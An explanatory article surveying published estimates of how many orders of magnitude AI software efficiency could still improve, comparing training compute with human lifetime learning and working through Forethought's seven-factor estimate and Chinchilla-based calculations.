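# How many orders of magnitude of improvement remain in AI software: the published estimates

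## What does it mean to say that AI software has room to improve?

AI systems improve when developers give them more computation or find better ways to use the computation they already have. The headroom of AI software is how much more efficiently it could use computation before reaching a practical limit. Researchers measure headroom in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a headroom of four means that software could become ten thousand times more efficient than at some starting point. Several groups have published estimates, usually as one input to a forecast of how fast AI, or an economy that runs on it, could grow.

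### Software, efficiency and effective compute

These forecasts measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One multiplication inside a neural network is an example. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, assumes in its economic model *GATE* (2025) that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Software has a wider meaning here than in everyday use. It covers everything other than computing power that makes AI better, including a cleaner collection of training text. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a simulation study from Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, counts as software algorithms, data, fine-tuning (further training that shapes an existing model), scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools or work in steps) and techniques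 applied while the model runs, such as letting it reason at length before it answers.

Better software can reduce the computation needed both to train an AI system and to run it. Training efficiency is how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level of capability; runtime efficiency is how little it takes to run a system of that capability. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite OpenAI's image-recognition measurements, in which the computation needed to train a system to a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and the computation needed to run one fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. Both kinds of efficiency doubled about every 15 or 16 months.

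A developer can use a gain in training efficiency to build an equally good system at lower cost or a better system at the same cost. Eth and Davidson give the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as an example of mostly lowering cost, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as an example of building a better system. They note that developers generally much prefer better systems.

Effective compute measures progress from chips and software on one scale. It is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency, which is set to 1 at some reference date. If new algorithms then reach the same result with a tenth of the computation, software efficiency rises to 10, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI uses the start of 2025 as its reference date. It acknowledges that a single efficiency number leaves out differences between scales, since an algorithm may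 save much more computation at one scale of training than at another.

### The limit, and where to count from

Software cannot improve forever. Forethought gives the example of a basic calculator, which could not match the thinking of a top human expert whatever program it ran. The minimum computation needed to run such thinking is somewhere between what a calculator and a modern data centre can provide, and there must also be a minimum needed to train a system capable of it. Epoch AI adds that, for a fair share of standard algorithms, running time already grows with the size of the problem as slowly as theory permits, so nobody will find a version that scales better.

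Nobody has proved a comparable bound for a system that does the work of a scientist, so "effective limit" means the level of software efficiency beyond which further improvement is impossible in practice, however much research goes into it. The limit also depends on the kind of AI, and a new paradigm could have a different one. Epoch AI describes its maximum as applying to the current paradigm of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), and Forethought's simulation leaves out the possibility that very capable AI would open up a radically different approach.

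It would be odd if the ceiling were just above the level of human researchers. Eth and Davidson point out that humans are only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, which is no reason to think they are the most intelligent that physics allows. This is an argument against a very low ceiling, but it can't be used to estimate how high the ceiling is.

Published estimates of how much AI software can improve use different starting points. Epoch AI counts from the software of early 2025. Forethought counts from the moment when AI can fully automate AI research, and calls such systems ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). It stipulates that ASARA replaces each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so that research labour rises 900-fold. AI companies had not reached this point in 2026. *What if automating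 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence, and its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites Anthropic's report that AI systems were completing 26% of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision.

The amount of headroom depends on the starting point, even for the same ceiling. Forethought puts the headroom at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from ASARA, but uses 9 to 19 in a variant of the same simulation that begins with earlier, weaker systems. The extra three orders of magnitude account for the progress it expects before ASARA. Under that allowance, six orders of magnitude of headroom from ASARA implies a ceiling about a thousand times higher than six from the software of 2025.

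### The software-only feedback loop

Most of the interest in headroom comes from one scenario, in which AI systems do all the research that improves AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of the AI researcher, or faster and more capable ones. These researchers then find further improvements, and the cycle repeats. If progress speeds up with each cycle, the result is a software-only takeoff, which many authors call a software intelligence explosion.

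The feedback loop could run quickly because, as Chan and colleagues observe, a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. They also estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer could have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

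Ideas also tend to become harder to find, which pushes in the other direction. Eth and Davidson illustrate the two forces with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, after which the same hardware can run two AI researchers. The pace of progress then depends on how many papers the next doubling takes. The table shows one case in which the number of papers required triples with each doubling and a faster case in which it grows by half. The last doubling in the faster case extends Eth and Davidson's pattern.

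| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers, if the requirement triples | Months | Papers, if it grows by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

When the requirement triples, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, and progress slows toward a halt. When it grows by half, each doubling takes 25% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but diminishing returns stop the loop only if difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

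The returns to software research, or r, show which force is stronger. This quantity is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so r is about 0.6 in the fizzling case and about 1.7 in the accelerating one. If r is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. Outside the toy model, better software also makes AI more capable, which can't be measured by counting copies. Forethought therefore counts an improvement as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would, and acknowledges that this conversion is speculative.

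Researchers can estimate r before full automation because its definition lets human effort stand in for AI effort. They compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Forethought uses a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting for fixed hardware and for returns that worsen over time.

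The newest treatment, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates the returns on efficiency, which determine how much research labour a fixed stock of chips supplies, from the returns on capability, which determine how much of the research AI can do at all. A software-only takeoff requires both to exceed 1. The point estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, both with wide margins, and a takeoff occurs in 49% of simulated draws. Tadepalli uses "effective compute" to mean the amount of research labour that AI supplies, measured in researcher-equivalents, rather than adjusted FLOP. These estimates make an accelerating loop a real possibility, but any range that extends below 1 also allows the loop to slow down and stop.

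### Why the models need a ceiling

On paper, a loop with r above 1 would double software infinitely many times in a finite period, which is impossible. In the toy model's accelerating case, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125, and so on, and this infinite series adds up to only 8 months.

More realistic inputs give the same result. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that ASARA makes progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about eleven days. It also assumes that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, so progress accelerates much less than in the toy model. With Forethought's median values, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last. Even so, without a ceiling, infinitely many doublings would fit into roughly eleven months, at which point software would be infinitely good.

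A model doesn't need a ceiling on software improvement if it is used only to study whether progress would accelerate. Tadepalli sets no ceiling, and defines a software intelligence explosion by how the growth rate behaves as technology increases without bound. This suits a study of the conditions for takeoff, but the model can't be used to estimate how much better AI would be when the acceleration ended, because in the model it never ends. Chan and colleagues specify that r above 1 accelerates progress only "for as long as this condition holds".

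The size of the burst depends on when the condition stops holding. Eth and Davidson note that r must be zero at the effective limit, because no amount of further research would then improve anything. Forethought builds this in by subtracting a fixed amount from r at every doubling, chosen so that r reaches zero exactly at the ceiling. Epoch AI scales down the growth rate of software as efficiency nears its maximum. Both calculations need a value for the ceiling as an input, which is why researchers have published values for a quantity that nobody can observe.

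The people who supplied those values acknowledge that they are uncertain. Epoch AI calls its own parameter "highly speculative", and Forethought says that its estimate of the limits involves "a fair amount of guesswork". In the online discussion *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the person who made Forethought's estimate agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range in the simulation, and said that a week of research and expert interviews might improve the figure substantially.

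The published defaults and ranges run from 4 to 16 orders of magnitude. The low figure is the default in the parameter table of Epoch AI's GATE, whose range extends down to a factor of 50, and the high figure is the top of Forethought's main range. These figures rest on three kinds of reasoning. One is a comparison with the brain, which appears to learn an expert's skills with far less computation than AI training uses, and which may itself be well short of the best possible learner. Another is the choice of a plausible parameter for a larger model of AI and the economy, sometimes with little argument for the value chosen. The third is extrapolation from past trends, on the grounds that a field that has gained several orders of magnitude in a decade probably has some more to come.

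## How far is AI training from the efficiency of human learning?

The human brain is the only learner known to reach expert skill in AI research, so it is a natural benchmark for how efficient learning software could become. The usual estimate for the computation in a lifetime of human learning is 10^24 FLOP. AI companies already use more than that in a single training run. For an AI with the same skill as a human expert, the difference between its training computation and the human figure is the part of the possible improvement for which the brain is a working example.

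### The computation in a human lifetime

The 10^24 figure is the brain's computation per second multiplied by the number of seconds a person takes to become a trained adult. The rate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software.

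Carlsmith relies most on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which send electrical spikes to one another across junctions called synapses. A simple model gives each synapse a single number, its weight, for how strongly a spike affects the receiving neuron. More elaborate models add details such as slower chemical signals or the activity of non-neuronal cells. The required computation depends on how much of this detail matters for thinking. He finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.

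Other methods serve mainly as checks. One scales up from a part of the brain whose function computers can already approximate. Estimates from the visual cortex give weak evidence that the range isn't much too low. Some neural-network models of the retina give higher estimates, but Carlsmith trusts those less. Another method derives an upper bound from the brain's energy use and Landauer's principle, which sets a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase information. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required.

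Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain would use about 10^24 FLOP in that time. Carlsmith's plausible range for the rate spans four orders of magnitude, which puts lifetime learning between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The calculation includes sleep, but leaving out a third of the hours would change the result very little compared with the uncertainty in the rate.

These numbers are estimates of how much computation would probably suffice to imitate the brain. They don't count the operations the brain performs, and they aren't a minimum, because there may be more efficient ways to do the same tasks. Carlsmith also assumes that memory and communication between chips never limit the computation. He warns that the experts he spoke to may lean toward low estimates, and that neuroscience is far from settling the matter. Researchers have had a wiring map of a worm with only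 302 neurons since 1986, but by the time of his report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

### Forethought's two comparisons

Forethought's short research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025) compares human learning with a future GPT-6. It assumes that training computation would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-6's training would then take 10^29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more than human learning. These figures are projections, not measurements of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

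In its August 2025 simulation study, Forethought instead assumes that a company trains ASARA with 10^28 FLOP, which makes the gap four orders of magnitude. Forethought calls this "a very toy calculation" and widens the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude, because the size of the training run and the brain's computation are both uncertain.

The table shows how the gap changes with the estimate of the brain's computing power. The first three rows cover Carlsmith's plausible range, and the last uses a level he thinks is very probably more than enough.

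| Brain computation (FLOP/s) | Lifetime learning (FLOP) | Gap from a 10^28 FLOP run (OOMs) | Gap from a 10^29 FLOP run (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 6 | 7 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 4 | 5 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 2 | 3 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | −2 | −1 |

In the last row, the AI would learn with less computation than a person does, so the brain would not be evidence that AI training has room to improve. Carlsmith considers that case unlikely. But the first three rows already span two to six orders of magnitude in the 10^28 column, so his uncertainty about the brain alone produces Forethought's whole range, without any uncertainty about the training run. If the run could be ten times larger or smaller than assumed, the range should be closer to one to seven.

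The size of the training run is almost as uncertain as the brain's computation. Forethought notes that its figure of 10^28 FLOP is a tenth of what it thinks the largest AI company could use by the end of the decade. In a forecast of AI scaling to 2030, Epoch AI estimates that chip production could support a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. If training ASARA took 9 × 10^29 FLOP, the gap would be about six orders of magnitude.

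The more compute the first ASARA's training uses, the larger the gap between its efficiency and that of human learning. A company that needs 10^29 FLOP to reach ASARA has worse software than one that needs 10^28, so it has further to go to reach the same limit. The headroom left at ASARA therefore depends partly on whether companies get there by building more data centres or by writing better algorithms.

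### The assumption of equal usefulness

Subtracting 24 from 28 gives a gap in training efficiency only if the two kinds of training produce equally good researchers. Forethought assumes that a unit of computation is, on average, as useful for AI research in ASARA as in a human expert's brain. The March note makes the same assumption for GPT-6, but says the model might turn out to be more or less useful than assumed.

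The assumption follows from how Forethought defines ASARA. Suppose a company trains ASARA on chips that deliver 10^21 FLOP/s, then runs it on the same chips. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, like a brain, the company can run the equivalent of a million people. That is enough to replace each of 1,000 human researchers with roughly 30 copies that think 30 times as fast.

If ASARA needed ten times as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the chips would support only 100,000 researcher-equivalents, well short of the definition. The 10^28 FLOP of training would also have produced a researcher less useful per unit of computation than the one produced by 10^24 FLOP of human learning, so the true gap would exceed four orders of magnitude. If ASARA instead did ten times as much research as a brain with the same computation, the true gap would be smaller than that.

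Forethought doesn't say how large the correction should be, but its August study estimates elsewhere that doubling the effective compute in training helps research about as much as quadrupling the number of copies. At that rate, a tenfold error in the assumption would move the gap by half an order of magnitude, to 4.5 or 3.5, and even a thousandfold error would move it by only 1.5. This estimate is speculative, but it suggests that the assumption matters less than the uncertainty about the brain.

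### The largest training run with a published estimate

In its overview of AI trends, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 500 times the computation in a human lifetime, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. Some newer models may have used more. Epoch AI finds that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, runs would grow from Grok 4's size to 10^28 FLOP in just under two years and to 10^29 in just over three.

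Estimates of training compute are often indirect. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, based on comments from Anthropic that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

Even an exact figure for Grok 4's training computation wouldn't give the gap in training efficiency, because Grok 4 cannot replace an AI company's research staff. A comparison with a human expert requires knowing how much computation the same software would need to train a system that could. Nobody knows that number, but Forethought's allowance of three orders of magnitude of software progress before ASARA implies an estimate. If all of that progress reduced the computation needed for training, the earlier software would have needed about 10^31 FLOP to produce ASARA, and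 its gap from human learning would have been seven orders of magnitude rather than 2.7.

The comparison may also understate the efficiency of AI training. A person who becomes an AI researcher learns one profession and a modest amount about everything else, whereas a large language model learns from text on law, medicine, cookery and thousands of other subjects in dozens of languages. Some of its training computation goes toward this breadth. A system that only had to match an expert in one field might need less, although nobody has shown that the breadth can be removed without harming the skill.

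The size of a training run is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting model. According to Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. If we count from Claude Opus 4 instead, using Epoch AI's speculative figure for its training compute, the distance to 10^24 FLOP is 2.2 orders of magnitude.

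Both sides of the comparison also leave out what it took to find the learning algorithm. The figure for the brain starts at birth, so it excludes the evolution that produced the brain. The figure for an AI system covers its training run but excludes the earlier experiments, for which Transformer reports that companies use a lot of computation. These exclusions are reasonable if the question is how efficiently a finished algorithm learns, but they mean that the 10^24 figure doesn't show how much computation researchers would need to discover an algorithm as good as the brain's.

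### Learning from less data

People also learn from much less data than language models do. This is a difference in data efficiency, which is how few examples a learner needs. The gaps above concern how few operations a learner needs, and a learner can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Forethought estimates that a brain has about 10^14 synapses and takes in about 10^9 data points, one per second for 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, or about 500,000 words for each of those data points.

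A language model trained with as much computation as the brain uses in a human lifetime could still need far more data. Chinchilla scaling, a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, recommends about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) for each parameter (an adjustable number in a neural network, roughly corresponding to a synapse). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Under these rules, the best use of 10^24 FLOP is a model with about 90 billion parameters, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. That is 1,800 times as many data points as the brain receives, for the same computation. The brain uses about 10^15 operations on each data point, compared with about 5 × 10^11 for the model.

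Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model reads. This is evidence about data efficiency, and doesn't by itself show that AI training wastes computation. The comparison of data is also rough, because counting one data point per second of human experience is a convention, and a second of sight and sound contains much more information than the word fragment that counts as one data point for a model.

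The two kinds of efficiency are related, though. Good data may become scarce before computation does, and a learner that gets more from each example could then keep improving when a less efficient one could not. Conversely, Forethought thinks the brain has too little data for its size, and gives this as one reason to expect that software could improve on human learning.

### Disagreement about the brain

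The estimates so far rely on Carlsmith's figures and assume that AI software will match and then exceed the brain's efficiency. Other writers disagree about how much computation the brain's abilities require, how AI would reach the brain's efficiency, and whether it could improve much further.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, put the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, five or six orders of magnitude above the figure used in the 10^24 estimate. Allyn-Feuer works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders is a research engineer at OpenAI. They give an 80% chance that human-level AI will need computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. AI might need much less because it has fewer design constraints than a brain, or much more because early versions of a technology tend to be poor.

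This range concerns the cost of running AI. The paper uses it to judge whether AI could do human work for less than $25 an hour, so it can't directly replace Forethought's range of two to six orders of magnitude for training. The paper's estimate of the brain's computing power can still be used in the lifetime calculation, which then gives 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP. By that estimate, an ASARA trained with 10^28 FLOP would already learn more efficiently than a person, and all remaining headroom would have to come from exceeding the brain's efficiency.

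The difference is just as large for the computation needed to run AI. The chips in Forethought's example could run a million human-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but only between one and ten at the rate Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign to the brain. Their 80% range starts no lower than 10^16 FLOP/s, so it excludes the level that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. If AI ran at the bottom of their range, software would have made it four orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain at runtime. If AI needed the computation at the top of the range, it would be far less efficient than the brain when it first matched human ability, and it would be unclear whether software could close that gap.

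Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects a new kind of algorithm to close the gap. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a fairly simple learning procedure that today's language models lack, and that AI built on it would need far less computation than language models do. He also expects the change to be abrupt. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive that language models can't, reaching superintelligence would take 30 person-years of research or fewer.

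Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that the first version of a new method is unlikely to be efficient. It might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and researchers would then need time to reduce that by three orders of magnitude. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human data and get useful results earlier. Others point out that evolution proceeds by small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separate improvements. Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well, but replies that it wouldn't do anything language models can't already do until it was almost complete.

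Byrnes's view matters for headroom mostly because it affects when the gap would close. If people found the brain's algorithm before they automated AI research, ASARA would start close to human efficiency, and the two to six orders of magnitude of headroom would already be used up. If language models automated the research first, they might find the algorithm and cross most of the gap in one step, instead of through the steady doublings in Forethought's simulation.

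His view also raises a problem with using the 10^24 figure as evidence about software limits. The brain shows that some learner can reach expert skill with that much computation, but not that deep learning can. Forethought leaves radically new paradigms out of its simulation, yet it counts the whole gap between AI training and human learning as progress that software could make. If closing that gap requires a new paradigm, the current one could have less than four orders of magnitude of improvement left.

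Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks the brain is already close to the practical limit. He argues that it is efficient in energy, space, speed, the number of steps its basic circuits take, and how much it learns from each observation. On this view, human-level AI needs roughly 10^24 FLOP of training, and superintelligence needs far more. When GPT-4 was a leading model, Cannell estimated that its training took about 10^25 FLOP and judged it already more competent than the average person at most office work.

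Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, has argued the opposite. He estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows at its temperature, and he also expects the efficiency of its software to be below 1% of the theoretical maximum. Much of this argument is about energy per operation, which is a property of hardware and doesn't show how much software could improve. A learner on perfect hardware could still perform far more operations than it needs. The relevant parts of Cannell's case are the claims about circuits and learning, which are harder to check against a physical limit.

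Critics of Cannell also compare brains and AI to birds and aircraft. Aircraft may be less efficient than birds on measures such as energy per kilogram carried, but they are far more useful for transport and war. AI could likewise do more research per dollar than people without beating the brain on each of Cannell's measures. This is a good reason not to treat those measures as a limit on what AI can do, but it gives no estimate of how much computation better software could save.

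If Cannell is right, AI training can become no more efficient than human learning. On Forethought's central figures, ASARA would then have four orders of magnitude of improvement left. That would fall to one order of magnitude if the first ASARA needed only about as much training computation as Cannell attributes to GPT-4.

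## How much better than the brain could learning software become?

Cannell thinks the brain is already close to the best possible learner. Forethought thinks the effective limit is another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, which is more than half of the headroom it expects after ASARA. Because nobody has a better learner than the brain to measure, Davidson and Houlden, who wrote Forethought's August 2025 study, list seven ways in which human learning falls short of what software might do. For each, they give a range for how much more efficient learning would be without that shortcoming.

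| Shortcoming of human learning | Possible gain (factor) | Possible gain (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| Little of the data is relevant | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| The data could be better | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Physical constraints on the brain's algorithm | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Most people fall short of the best possible brain | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| The learning algorithm itself could be better | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
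| People coordinate slowly | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven multiplied together | 7,290 to 9 × 10^13 | 3.9 to 14.0 |

### The data a person learns from

By Forethought's figures, people learn from very little data for the size of their brains, about one data point for every 100,000 synapses. Under the Chinchilla rule, a language model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses should be trained on two million times as much data as a person gets. At one data point per second, collecting that data would take more than 60 million years.

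Forethought thinks biology explains the shortage, because organisms don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years. An AI developer can let many copies of a system gather experience at once and pool the results. The range for this entry is wide, from 10 to 100,000, because it is uncertain whether a rule for language models applies to brains at all.

The next entry is relevance, which Forethought describes as a gain of "at least" 3 to 10, so the upper figure isn't meant as a strict maximum. An expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on focused learning, and at school spent some of those hours on poetry and history. An AI system could study its subject 24 hours a day, which gives the lower figure of 3.

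Some of the time this calculation treats as wasted may be useful. Sleep seems to help people retain what they learn, and a researcher's language and common sense come largely from ordinary life. An AI that skipped all of this would need to get the same abilities some other way.

Even relevant material is often badly presented. People learn faster from an outstanding teacher who has organised the subject carefully, and AI could go further by assembling material for each stage of learning and including demonstrations of work better than any human's. Forethought estimates that this would improve learning by a factor of 3 to 300. Only a system that already works at that level could produce the demonstrations, so this part of the gain would arrive late in a takeoff. Producing good data also takes computation, and Forethought acknowledges that AI companies may have to spend much more on this than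 they did in the past.

These three entries make up between half and three-fifths of the total for all seven, so much of the estimate depends on where better data would come from. One reader of the study objected that recent progress came partly from using up existing text, and that no number of AI researchers could find a second internet. Davidson agreed that the treatment of data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He expects AI systems to get new data by finding untapped sources, building virtual environments to practise in and recording themselves doing tasks. He also noted that internet text is poorly suited to teaching many practical skills, so material written for the purpose might work much better. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show how large the gain would be.

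### The brain and its algorithm

Brains have physical limits that software can ignore. Signals travel slowly between distant regions, which restricts how the brain can organise its computation. A brain also can't reuse a synapse's weight elsewhere. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, applies the same weights at every position in a passage, so what it learns about a word in one position is available at all the others. Finally, each synapse changes according to nearby activity, whereas gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how every weight contributed to an error and adjusts them all together.

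Forethought guesses that removing these constraints would improve learning 3- to 100-fold, but gives two reasons why the gain might be smaller. Chips have constraints of their own, such as the time it takes to fetch numbers from memory. And evolution developed the brain's hardware and algorithm together, whereas researchers in a software-only takeoff would have to work with whatever chips they had. Also, nobody has shown that the brain's local learning rule is a handicap. People learn to speak from far less language than a transformer needs, despite having none of its advantages.

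Some people learn much faster than others with a brain of the same basic design, which suggests another source of improvement. A brain that combined all the most favourable mutations, and more changes of the same kind, might outperform anyone alive. Forethought thinks this could add more than 100 IQ points. It converts points into computation using a rough estimate that doubling the computation in lifetime learning adds about 30 points. A gain of 100 points is then equivalent to 3.3 doublings, or a factor of 10, which is the top of the range. The bottom of the range, a factor of 3, is equivalent to about 48 points.

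This conversion extends the IQ scale beyond the range of human scores. The scale ranks people against one another, and 100 points above the average is nearly seven standard deviations, so nobody alive today would be expected to score that high. It is hard to know what such a score would mean for research ability, or whether gaining 30 points would still require one doubling of computation at that level.

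Evolution also leaves bad designs in place when no small change would improve them. The standard example is a giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. The brain's learning algorithm could contain similar inefficiencies. The algorithm also has to fit in the genome, which Forethought says limits it to about 10^9 bits, while an AI system could run a far longer program and include some knowledge written in by hand. The range for this entry is 3 to 30.

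A longer program is not necessarily a better learner. Byrnes thinks the cortex owes its abilities to a fairly simple procedure. AI researchers spent decades writing knowledge into programs by hand, and systems that learned from data then overtook those programs. AI systems could write far more knowledge into programs than people did, but it isn't clear that this would save computation.

The last entry is coordination. People share what they know through language, which is slow and loses detail. Copies of an AI system could exchange their internal numerical states directly, which Forethought estimates would be worth a factor of 3 to 10 for large teams. This gain fits poorly in a list about training efficiency, because it would make a group more productive without reducing the computation each member needs to learn. It can still count as a software improvement in the broad sense, but then the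 comparison is with a community of human researchers rather than with one person's 10^24 FLOP.

### How undertrained is the brain?

The shortage of data is the largest entry, and the only one that comes from a formula fitted to experiments. DeepMind's Chinchilla researchers trained more than 400 language models and described the results with an equation for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

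L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The values published in 2022 are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term shrinks with more parameters, and the third shrinks with more training tokens.

With the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and its 10^9 data points, the second term, for parameters, is about 0.007 and the third, for data, is about 1.240. Nearly all the avoidable error therefore comes from the lack of data, and having so many synapses hardly helps. A smaller network with a little more data could reach the same loss with much less compute.

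Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the run that uses the least compute has the smallest N × D for which the parameter and data terms add up to 1.247. At that point, α times the parameter term equals β times the data term. Solving for N and D gives the following comparison.

| | Brain | Cheapest run with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^8 |
| Data points | 10^9 | 8.4 × 10^9 |
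| Parameter term | 0.007 | 0.563 |
| Data term | 1.240 | 0.684 |
| Total loss | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Computation (FLOP) | 6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^19 |

The smaller model has about 390,000 times fewer parameters and trains on eight times more data, which reduces the computation about 47,000-fold, or by 4.7 orders of magnitude. Forethought first read a reduction of more than five orders of magnitude off a chart, then reported 4.5 using code by Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher whose work on algorithmic progress it uses elsewhere. The small difference between 4.5 and 4.7 could come from slightly different coefficients. The arithmetic is sound, so the doubts are about its inputs.

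One doubtful input is the rate of one data point per second. A second of sight and sound contains so much information that it might count as many data points, but most seconds closely resemble the ones before them, so it might count as less than one.

The effect of richer data on the saving depends on whether the improved learner would have to process each token separately, as a language model does, or could take in a whole second of experience in one step, as the calculation assumes the brain does. The table gives the saving under both assumptions.

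| Tokens that one second of experience is worth | Saving if the learner processes each token separately (OOMs) | Saving if it takes in each second in one step (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | −0.7 | 2.3 |

If a second of experience is worth 100 tokens, the saving could be as little as one order of magnitude. At 1,000 tokens it could disappear, because the language model would need more computation than the brain to learn the same amount. If it took ten synapses to do the work of one parameter, the saving in the original calculation would fall from 4.7 to 3.7 orders of magnitude.

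The formula also may not describe brains. The Chinchilla researchers fitted it to models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest of those models had parameters, and by Forethought's count it gets a fifth as much data as the model trained on the least. The formula also predicts only how well a transformer guesses the next token, not how well an expert can do research.

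The comparison can't be taken literally. The run that uses the least compute in the calculation trains a model with 250 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Nobody thinks such a model could do the work of a trained scientist, however well its developers chose the amount of data. The calculation is useful only if brain-like learners follow a law of the same general shape with different constants, so that a very large network with very little data still wastes most of its computation.

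That is plausible, because evolution can add synapses to a brain more easily than it can add centuries to a life. But the size of the waste depends on the unknown constants. Forethought says that the best balance of size and data could be completely different for the brain, and its range goes down to a factor of 10. The result of 4.7 orders of magnitude is best read as near the top of that range, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 1,000.

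### Multiplying the seven factors

Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. The low estimates for the seven factors add up to 3.9 and the high estimates to 14.0, which Forethought rounds to a range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. It then lowers the top to 10, partly because 14 "seems extremely high" and partly because some factors may count the same gain twice.

Some of these gains could be double-counted. Carefully chosen material reduces the amount of data a learner needs, so better data and more data partly solve the same problem. Reusing weights counts as freedom from a physical constraint, but researchers could just as well call it a better learning algorithm. Some of the mutations that make one person cleverer than another presumably do so by improving the learning algorithm.

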